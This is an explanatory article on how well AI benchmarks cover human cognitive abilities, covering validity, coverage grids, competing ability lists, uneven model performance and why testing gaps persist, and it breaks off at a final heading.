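# How Well AI Benchmarks Cover Cognitive Abilities, and How to Tell Whether a Test Suite Is Complete

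## What does it mean for a set of tests to cover human abilities?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators, customers and journalists read the scores as evidence of what the model can do. Many readers also take many high scores as a sign that the system is competent in general, roughly as a capable person is. How well the scores support that conclusion depends on which human abilities the tests require. Psychologists and exam designers have worked on the same problem since the early twentieth century, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

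Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, each item is one problem, and a system earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to distinguish the task (short word problems) and the metric (exact match) from the phenomenon the designers want to measure, multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the task and the metric, but the claim that they represent mathematical reasoning needs justification. A suite is a collection of benchmarks that people interpret together, usually in the hope that one test covers what another omits.

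*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to 1962, when a set of standard reports compared commercial computers on prototype tasks to help buyers choose a machine. Those buyers knew what they needed the machine to do. The paper argues that the difficulty starts when researchers apply benchmarks to goals such as "language understanding", which have no clear boundaries.

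### Scores and abilities

A score depends on both the system and the test items, so it can change when the items change even if the system stays the same. An ability is a property of the system itself that explains its success across many tasks. Researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they have to infer it from the system's answers.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) graded questions from 0 to "5 or above" by how much knowledge of natural science each one requires. Llama-3.1-405B, an older model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of nearly 3,800 questions where that knowledge was the main demand. Repeating the 699 level-5 questions five hundred times would lower its average accuracy to below 40% but leave its estimated ability at 4.3. Zhou and colleagues define ability as the level at which the system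 succeeds half the time, which they find by fitting a curve to the success rate at each level. Repeating the hard questions gives level 5 more weight in the average but doesn't change the success rate at that level, so the curve stays the same.

Every inference of this sort needs a theory of how abilities produce answers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators nearly always have one and rarely state it. The simplest is classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

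φ = θ + ε

Classical test theory treats a test score as the test-taker's true score plus an error that averages out to zero over many items. Anyone who reports a plain percentage of correct answers in effect adopts this theory and its assumption that all items are equally informative. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, gives each item its own difficulty and models the chance of a correct answer as rising with the test-taker's ability. Two systems with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates if they missed different items.

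Jo and Wilson criticize applying both theories to AI because the theories treat mistakes as noise. That is tolerable for human test-takers, but language models fail systematically when a question's wording or layout changes, and a benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question. A gap between two systems' scores may therefore reflect a difference in ability, or wording that happened to suit one of them. A question can also require several skills. Even 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing.

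### General competence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for general competence in a machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (breadth and depth). A system can have one without the other. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

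Calling a system AGI is partly a claim about breadth, so high scores in some areas cannot make up for an area that nobody tested. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's published results were strong and spanned reasoning, software, science and professional work, but no direct evaluation of Astra was available for some other proposed components of general intelligence.

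### Validity

Psychologists use the term "content validity" for the degree to which a test's items represent everything its designers want to measure. A driving test held only on dry weekday afternoons would lack content validity, because passing it wouldn't show whether a candidate can drive at night. This would be true even if the examiners marked carefully and agreed with one another, and a candidate who passed on Monday would pass again on Tuesday.

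Now imagine that the examiners always use the same two-mile route and that the local driving schools drill their pupils on it. Some candidates pass because they remember where the junctions are. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Content validity is one contributor to this broader idea. Both concepts come from psychological testing, where researchers had to measure attributes, such as personality, that they could not check directly. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the founding article on construct validity in 1955.

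Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains why adding more questions of the same kind does not show that a test measures a broader ability. Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. More questions would make it safer to infer how the model would do on others of that kind, but would not support the further inference that it has "strong reasoning ability". The chapter's example is a coding benchmark whose designers copied the items from a popular tutorial website. The rankings are stable and the benchmark passes every internal check, but the top models turn out to be the ones whose training data included the website. The benchmark has very precisely measured memory for particular solutions.

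Failures like this also occur in benchmarks that developers rely on. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly. BBQ is a question-answering test of social bias, but the ranking from its accuracy score was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues tentatively conclude that it may measure reasoning. They add that it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model. A suite that relied on BBQ could therefore appear to cover bias while providing very little evidence about it.

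Content validity is harder to check by computer. The Stanford chapter treats it as a matter of expert judgement, in which specialists define the ability, go through the items and look for what is missing. A "reasoning" benchmark may contain only arithmetic word problems, with no causal, spatial or analogical reasoning. Bean and colleagues give a subtler example, AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about the same mathematics with awkward numbers. Because a test can include a topic but omit part of its range of difficulty, a bare list of topics is a poor record of what a suite covers.

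### Coverage as a grid

A better record is a grid with abilities down the side and levels of difficulty across the top. Coverage is the share of the cells that a suite tests with enough items to give a result. An empty or nearly empty cell is a coverage gap. Here is an invented suite of 10,000 items, set against four abilities at five levels:

| Ability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
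|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 700 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 300 | 0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Social understanding | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid has 20 cells and the items fall in 9 of them, so coverage is 45%. Adding another 90,000 items to those same cells would leave it at 45%. The average score over the whole suite would hide the gaps, since 99% of the items test reading or quantitative reasoning and a system with no spatial reasoning at all would lose nothing. (Real items are messier than the table, because many of them belong in several rows at once.)

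Large real collections also have gaps. The battery that Zhou and colleagues assembled contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, most of them published at AI conferences in 2024. Most of those benchmarks required no spatial reasoning or modelling of other people's minds, and the team had only about 300 items for estimating how well AI models do the latter. This is partly because the battery was limited to text. But Zhou and colleagues chose the benchmarks to represent the field as it stood, so the gaps also indicate what benchmark designers had been building.

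In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a grid for policy makers that rates AI on nine human abilities at five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 is performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. Standard tests were often available for the middle levels, but the OECD had to rely on expert judgement for the upper levels and for whole areas such as social interaction and creativity. It plans to identify the levels where tests are inadequate and to begin developing new tests in 2027.

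### Complete relative to what?

The 45% coverage in the invented example depends partly on which abilities and difficulty levels are counted, and the test items don't determine either choice. Adding long-term memory as a fifth ability, with no items to test it, lowers coverage to 9 of 25 cells, or 36%. Counting only reading comprehension and quantitative reasoning, at levels 2 to 4, raises the same suite's coverage to 6 of 6 cells without any new questions.

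The remaining choice is how many items a cell needs. If a system gets half the items in a cell right, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 2,500 items and about 15 with 40. A 15-point margin may be enough to tell a hopeless system from a competent one, but not to rank two good ones. Requiring 100 items per cell would exclude both cells for social understanding and give a coverage of 35%. Having enough items is necessary but not sufficient, because the items in a cell are a sample of all those that could have gone there. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-chosen sample can be better evidence than a large one chosen for convenience.

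Researchers make these choices differently. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, while the OECD includes physical skills, so a suite that covered everything on the Hendrycks list would still leave parts of the OECD's grid empty. Hendrycks and colleagues set the top of the range at a well-educated adult, while the OECD sets it at every aspect of the human ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe their list as a starting point. They expect that some parts of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have cognitive processes that people lack.

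So no test suite is complete in an absolute sense. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are a jumble of categories, including one for carrots, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", opens onto the street. They compare the museum to benchmarks that researchers present as measures of general ability, and the criticism seems right for those benchmarks. Any stated list of abilities will also leave something out, but it lets other people check whether a suite covers what it claims to cover.

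Checking coverage means answering three questions. Would a system with every ability on the list be competent in the way people mean? Does the suite test every ability on the list, at every level and with enough items? And did the system pass because it has those abilities, or for some other reason, like the pupils who had learned the route?

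## Which abilities should be on the list?

A system can have every ability on a list and still fall short of general competence if the list is poor. Four groups have recently drawn up lists for AI, each from different evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues used a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from intelligence tests. Burnell and colleagues drew on cognitive science as a whole, Zhou and colleagues adapted a list meant for both people and machines, and the OECD relied on panels of experts.

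### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is a map of human mental abilities that takes its name from the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It came out of a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for inferring abilities from the way test scores vary together. Suppose several hundred people take a vocabulary test, a general-knowledge test and two tests of mentally rotating shapes. People with large vocabularies usually know a lot of facts, and people who do well on one rotation test usually do well on the other. The link between vocabulary and rotation is weaker. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden dimensions, called factors, that would produce this pattern. In its simplest form it treats each score x as

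x = λF + u

where F is the person's standing on the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and u is everything peculiar to the test, including luck. If two tests share only this factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a knowledge test with a loading of 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. Psychologists can observe only the correlations, so they work backwards to the loadings and the number of factors.

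The factors usually correlate too. If the verbal and rotation factors correlate at 0.5, the vocabulary test will correlate at 0.28 with a rotation test whose loading is 0.7 (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7). A second round of analysis can group these factors under a broader one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a 2025 paper on scoring general intelligence, describes the resulting hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed above them, and one general factor at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this model over the past three decades. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has more than 80 narrow abilities and 16 broad ones, including smell, touch and several kinds of bodily skill.

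Factor analysis can find an ability only if somebody has tested it and the test-takers differ in it. If every adult could do something equally well, their scores would not vary and no factor would appear. This matters little to psychologists comparing adults, but an AI system may lack an ability that every adult has. The model also has critics within psychology, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to a 2019 article by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom on challenges to it.

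### Ten domains and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, turned the model into ten domains worth 10 points each. They split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and dropped smell, touch and nearly all bodily movement. They count a system that scores 100% as AGI. The table gives one kind of task from each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

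| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
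| Long-term memory storage | Repeat an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Trace a route to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 58% in an earlier version of the paper. Small differences like this are expected, because the definition consists of task descriptions with examples, and people grade the answers themselves using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

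GPT-4 scored zero in vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored ten points across the two domains, a third of its 30-point overall gain. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage. The tasks in that domain require a system to retain new information, for example by summarising a draft the user showed it yesterday or applying a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Developers partly make up for this with long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, and with tools that search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is.

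Both models are now old, but Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still showed only these two in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent, though he doubted it would reach 100%. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary research and engineering would close most of the remaining gap. In the same essay, Khoja, who co-authored the definition, gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

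A newer memory score would depend on what counts as remembering. An agent that writes notes to a file and rereads them the next morning could repeat an address it was given the day before, and so pass the task as written. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues say that retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for the integrated memory that real learning requires. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge its memory by how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. The same agent could therefore gain several points or none. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, argues more generally that the psychological theory is fixed but its application to machines is not. Scorers still have to choose how to adapt the human tests, what memory aids to allow and how to weight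 the domains.

### Faculties, scales and expert ratings

Burnell and colleagues started from a wider body of evidence than test scores, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Their list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and managing one's own thinking)
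- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing habitual responses

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these to work together. The sub-abilities go well beyond what school-style tests usually cover. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to buy milk when you reach the shop, and forgetting information that is wrong or out of date. Social cognition includes deception and persuasion, which Burnell and colleagues note could be harmful, so a suite that covered their whole list would have to test for both.

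They also explain why they left out processing speed, propensities and creativity. Processing speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it alongside every faculty, because a system that takes six hours to fix a coding bug is less useful than one that takes a minute. Propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, describe what a system tends to do, while the list covers what it can do. Creativity is hard to separate from other abilities and hard to judge objectively. People often define a creative product as novel and of high quality, but quality is largely a matter of taste, and both features may just be signs of intelligent behaviour. Burnell and colleagues cover some of the ingredients of creativity elsewhere, including the ability to produce varied ideas.

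Zhou and colleagues adapted an earlier taxonomy of 14 capabilities, drawn from human psychology, animal cognition and AI, for language models and added scales for knowledge. Eleven of their 18 scales cover thinking and communication: attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; and spatio-physical reasoning. Five cover knowledge of everyday life and of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes, because either can make a question harder without requiring more of any particular ability.

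The OECD's nine scales for AI capabilities cover vision, the handling of objects, robotic intelligence, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking) and memory (with knowledge and learning). A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the first release. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, level 5 on every scale could mark human-level general intelligence.

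In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts rated AI as of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales. The experts had put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it could not yet do at the upper ones. The OECD acknowledges that ratings near the middle were partly a result of this design, so they do not show that AI was about halfway to human ability. The ratings also draw on different systems. The rating of 3 for creativity was based partly on AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at level 2. The OECD expected many researchers to disagree with its judgements and planned a first update for early 2026.

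The lists compare as follows. "Omitted" means that an ability has no heading and no substantial part of one.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Two domains | A faculty, with learning separate | Only stored knowledge | Shares a scale with knowledge and learning |
| Working memory | A domain | Under executive functions | Omitted | No scale of its own |
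| Metacognition | Only avoiding invented answers | A faculty | Three scales | Shares a scale with critical thinking |
| Attention | Only some search tasks | A faculty | A scale | No scale of its own |
| Social understanding | Spread over several domains | A faculty | A scale | A scale |
| Sight and hearing | Two domains | Under perception | Omitted | Vision has a scale; speech is under language |
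| Speed | A domain | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Creativity | Only fluency of ideas | Omitted | Omitted | A scale |
| Bodily skill | Only moving a pointer | Motor control, under generation | Omitted | Two scales |

### Metacognition on the four lists

A list with a blank in the table can still partly cover that ability, and even lists that share a heading can differ in what they cover under it. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues' list tests part of metacognition under long-term memory retrieval. One question asks for the key strategy that Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa, and a system that knows the limits of its knowledge should say so instead of inventing a strategy. Avoiding such inventions is worth 4 points out of 100, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The list contains little else that tests a system's knowledge of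 its own thinking.

The Napoleon question would involve only a small part of metacognition as Burnell and colleagues define it. Their ten sub-abilities include judging how well one has learned something, noticing one's own errors, remembering where a piece of information came from and choosing what to study next. A student who never invents an answer may still waste a week revising chapters she already knows, and a test suite could cover the whole Hendrycks list without testing for that weakness.

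Like the OECD, Zhou and colleagues divide metacognition into regulating one's own thinking, knowing what one knows, and recognising which information a problem requires. This agreement isn't independent, because José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang Chen wrote the OECD scale and also worked on the paper by Zhou and colleagues.

The OECD combines the three parts into one scale. At level 1, a robot works out whether it can make vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests. At level 3, a robot meets an unfamiliar kind of door handle and has to look for information or experiment. At level 5, an assistant searches a computer for a file whose name relates to an eclipse, decides how close a match is good enough, and emails the file to a colleague. It is hard to see why finding the file should be two levels harder than opening the door. The order depends heavily on the writers' judgement, and the OECD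 has found similar problems between scales. Its experts placed the ability to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3 for metacognition, but critical thinking at level 5 for language.

The lists disagree even more about working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues place it under executive functions because it requires memory and attention to work together, and sometimes reasoning too. Zhou and colleagues consider it one of the human categories that are "not very insightful" for AI. GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 gives some support to their doubts. It earned both points for working memory with text, and the six points it lost were all on tasks with sounds, images or combinations of the two, so the low score may reflect difficulty processing images and sound more than poor working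 memory.

### Should a list for machines be a list of human abilities?

Hendrycks and colleagues justify the choice by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. The OECD adds a practical reason: human abilities change slowly, so a scale built on them stays useful as new AI systems replace old ones. Most jobs were also designed for people, so their requirements are much easier to match to human abilities than to purely machine ones. In a 2026 working paper, the OECD matched its nine scales to occupational requirements and found AI closest to the occupations that consist of routine information processing and administrative work.

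Evidence for a list of human abilities doesn't automatically apply to AI. Factor analysis shows which skills correlate in people, who have similar brains and learn in broadly similar ways. The same skills may not correlate in language models. Burnell and colleagues point out that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may have no counterpart in AI. But a category that poorly matches how an AI system works can still describe something its users need. For example, a person may need an assistant to remember last week's instructions, whether or not it has anything like human long-term memory.

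Machines also have abilities that people lack. A person reads text with the eyes, or with the fingers in braille. A language model receives it directly as tokens, which are chunks of characters converted into numbers. The model never has to pick out letters on a page, which may be one reason models have had trouble with spelling. GPT-4 failed the small part of the Hendrycks test on letters, which includes guessing the missing letter in "do_r". Burnell and colleagues therefore include text perception in their list, although it is not strictly a human ability. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

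Their other examples are LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and generating images directly. Hendrycks and colleagues already award 3 of their 100 points for generating images and short videos, including a video of someone typing on a keyboard. So even the list most closely tied to human testing includes something that very few well-educated adults could produce unaided.

Bodily skills raise a different problem, because people have them and many jobs require them. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them in order to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a reasonable boundary for a definition of intelligence, but a system could score 100% and still be unable to make a bed. Burnell and colleagues include motor control but do not develop touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail, because they think it is unclear how much these senses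 matter for intelligent behaviour. The OECD has two scales for physical skills and also considers embodiment when rating social interaction, where it put GPT-4o at level 2 partly because the model has no body. By that standard, a chatbot could never reach level 5 for social interaction, however well it understood people.

Another way to make a list is to start from what AI systems get wrong. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala et al., 2026) reviews the literature on recurring failures and sorts them under five headings: keeping a persistent state, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning. This approach can pick up weaknesses that tests for people miss because people rarely have them. But it can only include failures researchers have already noticed, and engineers may fix some of those within a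 year or two. It works better as a supplement to a list of human abilities than as a replacement.

### Objections to the percentage

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the Hendrycks framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A very fast system can earn 9 points for speed, which almost makes up for having no long-term memory. The weights within domains are equally questionable, since planning a sequence of actions is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

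Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, a single total can hide a crippling weakness, and evaluators should publish the whole profile. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and that the knowledge questions sample only some subjects. Their "well-educated adult" is also an idealisation, because a score of 100% means mastery of every tested area, which a college degree does not guarantee.

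*A bad definition of AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong the week after the paper appeared, argues that language models lack something that most people have and that is hard to name. Revising the weights would not answer this complaint. The writer had asked a language model to make a change and then asked whether it had been a good idea. The model replied, in effect, that it was a terrible one. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the haircut they request and then tells them they look awful.

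In the anecdote, the model could tell that the change was bad as soon as somebody asked, but it didn't speak up beforehand. That failure is closer to a propensity than a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave propensities off their list of faculties, but recommend that evaluators test for them separately. Todd's doubt is broader. He guesses that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark.

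## Why would many new benchmarks be needed?

A list of abilities is of little use without tests for them. Burnell and colleagues think that useful benchmarks exist for some of their ten faculties, including perception and problem solving, but that there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They base this on their own judgement rather than a survey. They add that many of the good benchmarks are fully public, so their questions may have been in a system's training data.

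The gaps matter because a claim of general competence covers every ability on the list. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults on each of the ten faculties, and would treat a score below the human median on even one as a significant weakness. A developer with results for only six faculties would have to guess how the system compares on the other four.

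With people, the guess would often be right. An employer who hires a mathematician doesn't check whether she can remember an instruction or notice that a colleague is upset. Most adults can do both, and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. There is much less reason to make that kind of guess about AI systems.

### Jaggedness

AI performance is often jagged, meaning that models are very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, for example, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. They ran the request ten times per model, scored the pages by hand and used a chess program to check that the positions were legal.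 The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, with a board and draggable pieces, but they did not complete the task reliably. The most common fault was an invalid endgame, such as one where it is White's turn and Black is already in check.

Mineault and colleagues then gave repeated feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hoping it would change its approach. It could have checked each position with chess software that the page already loaded, but it stuck to its failing strategy. They see this as a failure of metacognition and cognitive flexibility. They argue that a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the endgames worked. That is plausible, although they didn't test any novices. They also think newer models may no longer have this fault.

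AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the test-taker mentally rotates, projects or completes stacks of blocks. People scored about 94–97%, while every model that could process images scored below about 45%. Guessing would earn 25%. Only 16 people took part, on 60 questions, but the small sample can't explain a gap of about 50 points. Most of the benchmarks in Zhou and colleagues' battery required no spatial reasoning, so a developer who relied on that battery would have been unlikely to notice this weakness.

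Recent models also make mistakes on easy questions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, presents as a test of reliability. Each model has to answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the best models solved nearly every family of tasks at least once, but none of the 18 models got through all the repeats and variants without an error. The top score was 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The models' problem with these tasks is more unreliability than inability. The same generation of models excels at advanced mathematics, so success on hard problems does not guarantee success on easy ones.

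Progress can be uneven even within one kind of task. The research group METR records how long software tasks take people and which of them AI agents can complete. The length of task at which a model succeeds half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. Mineault and colleagues used the same data to study how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They describe the chance of completing a task of length t as

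S(t) = 0.8^((t/t₈₀)^k)

where t₈₀ is the length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, k is 1. If the risk falls as the work goes on, k is lower. Take a system that completes 80% of one-hour tasks. With k at 1, it would complete only 11% of ten-hour tasks. Mineault and colleagues put k at about 0.68 for models since GPT-4, which gives 34%, and at about 0.36 for people, which gives 60%.

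The shape of the curve barely changed between GPT-4 and Mythos, even though Mythos can complete far longer tasks. Mineault and colleagues infer that developers have reduced the number of mistakes per step without giving models the human ability to notice and recover from mistakes. But the human figure could also come from mixing experts with beginners. Such a group would produce a similarly slow decline even if nobody recovered from a mistake, because beginners would cause most of the failures on short tasks and experts would achieve most of the successes on long ones.

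### The tests in launch reports

Developers could cope with jaggedness by testing everything. To find out what they do test, Mineault and colleagues collected the benchmarks from the launch reports of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. They found 37 different benchmarks and sorted them with a scheme, adapted from Liu and colleagues, that divides mental functions into three tiers.

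| Tier | State of AI | Examples of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High capability | Seeing, understanding and producing language, recognising faces |
| 2 | Partial progress | Planning, logical reasoning, working memory, attention |
| 3 | Rarely explored | Cognitive flexibility, social reasoning, empathy, self-reflection, lifelong learning |

Mineault and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to assign mental functions to each benchmark and sort it into the tier of its highest-tier function. They ran the process 50 times to see how stable the results were. Almost all the benchmarks fell into tier 2, with two clear exceptions. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, so it requires cognitive flexibility. τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench) requires social reasoning because the model has to cooperate with users in customer support. ARC-AGI-2 may not separate the best systems for much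 longer, since four teams passed 85% on it in results announced on 4 December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The audit is useful but rough. Rerunning the sort can show whether GPT-5.2's classifications are consistent, but not whether they are correct. The result also follows partly from how the tiers are defined, since tier 3 consists of functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, and few benchmarks would be expected to test them. Some of those functions, such as the control of involuntary bodily processes, may never matter for a language model. The audit also covers only what three companies chose to report. University researchers may have written good tests of self-reflection that no company uses, in which case part of the problem is that companies have not adopted existing tests. Mineault and colleagues chose the launch reports because companies optimise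 their models against the tests in them, so the omissions are likely to affect what the models become good at.

Self-reflection and lifelong learning closely match metacognition and learning, two of the gaps that Burnell and colleagues identified. The two papers seem to disagree about attention, which is in the well-tested middle tier, possibly because Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty, and a benchmark can require attention without isolating it.

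Easy tests had also become rare in the launch reports. GPT-4's 2023 report included several benchmarks that went no higher than tier 1, but the suites of late 2025 hardly tested those functions on their own. Mineault and colleagues infer that the field assumes modern models have mastered them. Models' errors on Humanity's First Exam suggest that developers should keep some easy tests.

Large benchmarks also contain some repeated questions. AI Evaluation Digest reports that DeepMind researchers found about 740 near-copies among the questions in MMLU, a popular benchmark covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Of these, 212 were exact copies, and 78 questions appeared under both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine", so a model that can answer one of those 78 gets credit for it twice.

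Filling the gaps would take far more than four new benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues list ten sub-abilities for metacognition alone. Testing each at five levels of difficulty, with 100 items per level, would require 5,000 items. Burnell and colleagues also want every faculty tested in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability. Even if scores on existing benchmarks rise together, we can infer little from that about abilities that hardly any of them test.

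### Why the gaps persist

Some abilities are much cheaper to test than others. If a question has a single correct answer, a program can mark thousands of attempts for almost nothing. Developers can use the same program for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A good set of arithmetic problems therefore helps developers measure and improve a model's arithmetic. No program that simple can decide whether a chatbot comforted a grieving user well, so developers need human judges, or another model whose judgement somebody has to check.

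Mineault and colleagues argue that progress concentrates where training data and measurements are plentiful. Some abilities leave few traces in training text. People monitor their own thinking privately, have a particular insight only once, and do much of their social reasoning in conversations that never reach the internet. A published proof, for example, rarely includes the wrong turns its author noticed and abandoned. This would explain why the same abilities are missing from both training data and tests, but the audit alone can't establish this hypothesis about the cause of jaggedness.

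Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Most of these tests use tasks with easily verified results, and AI has improved rapidly on them. When Kapoor and colleagues had agents do open-ended research in a project called CRUX, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are first results from one kind of work, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. But the results illustrate the risk of judging how well AI can do a whole occupation by only the tasks that a computer can mark.

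### The Kaggle hackathon

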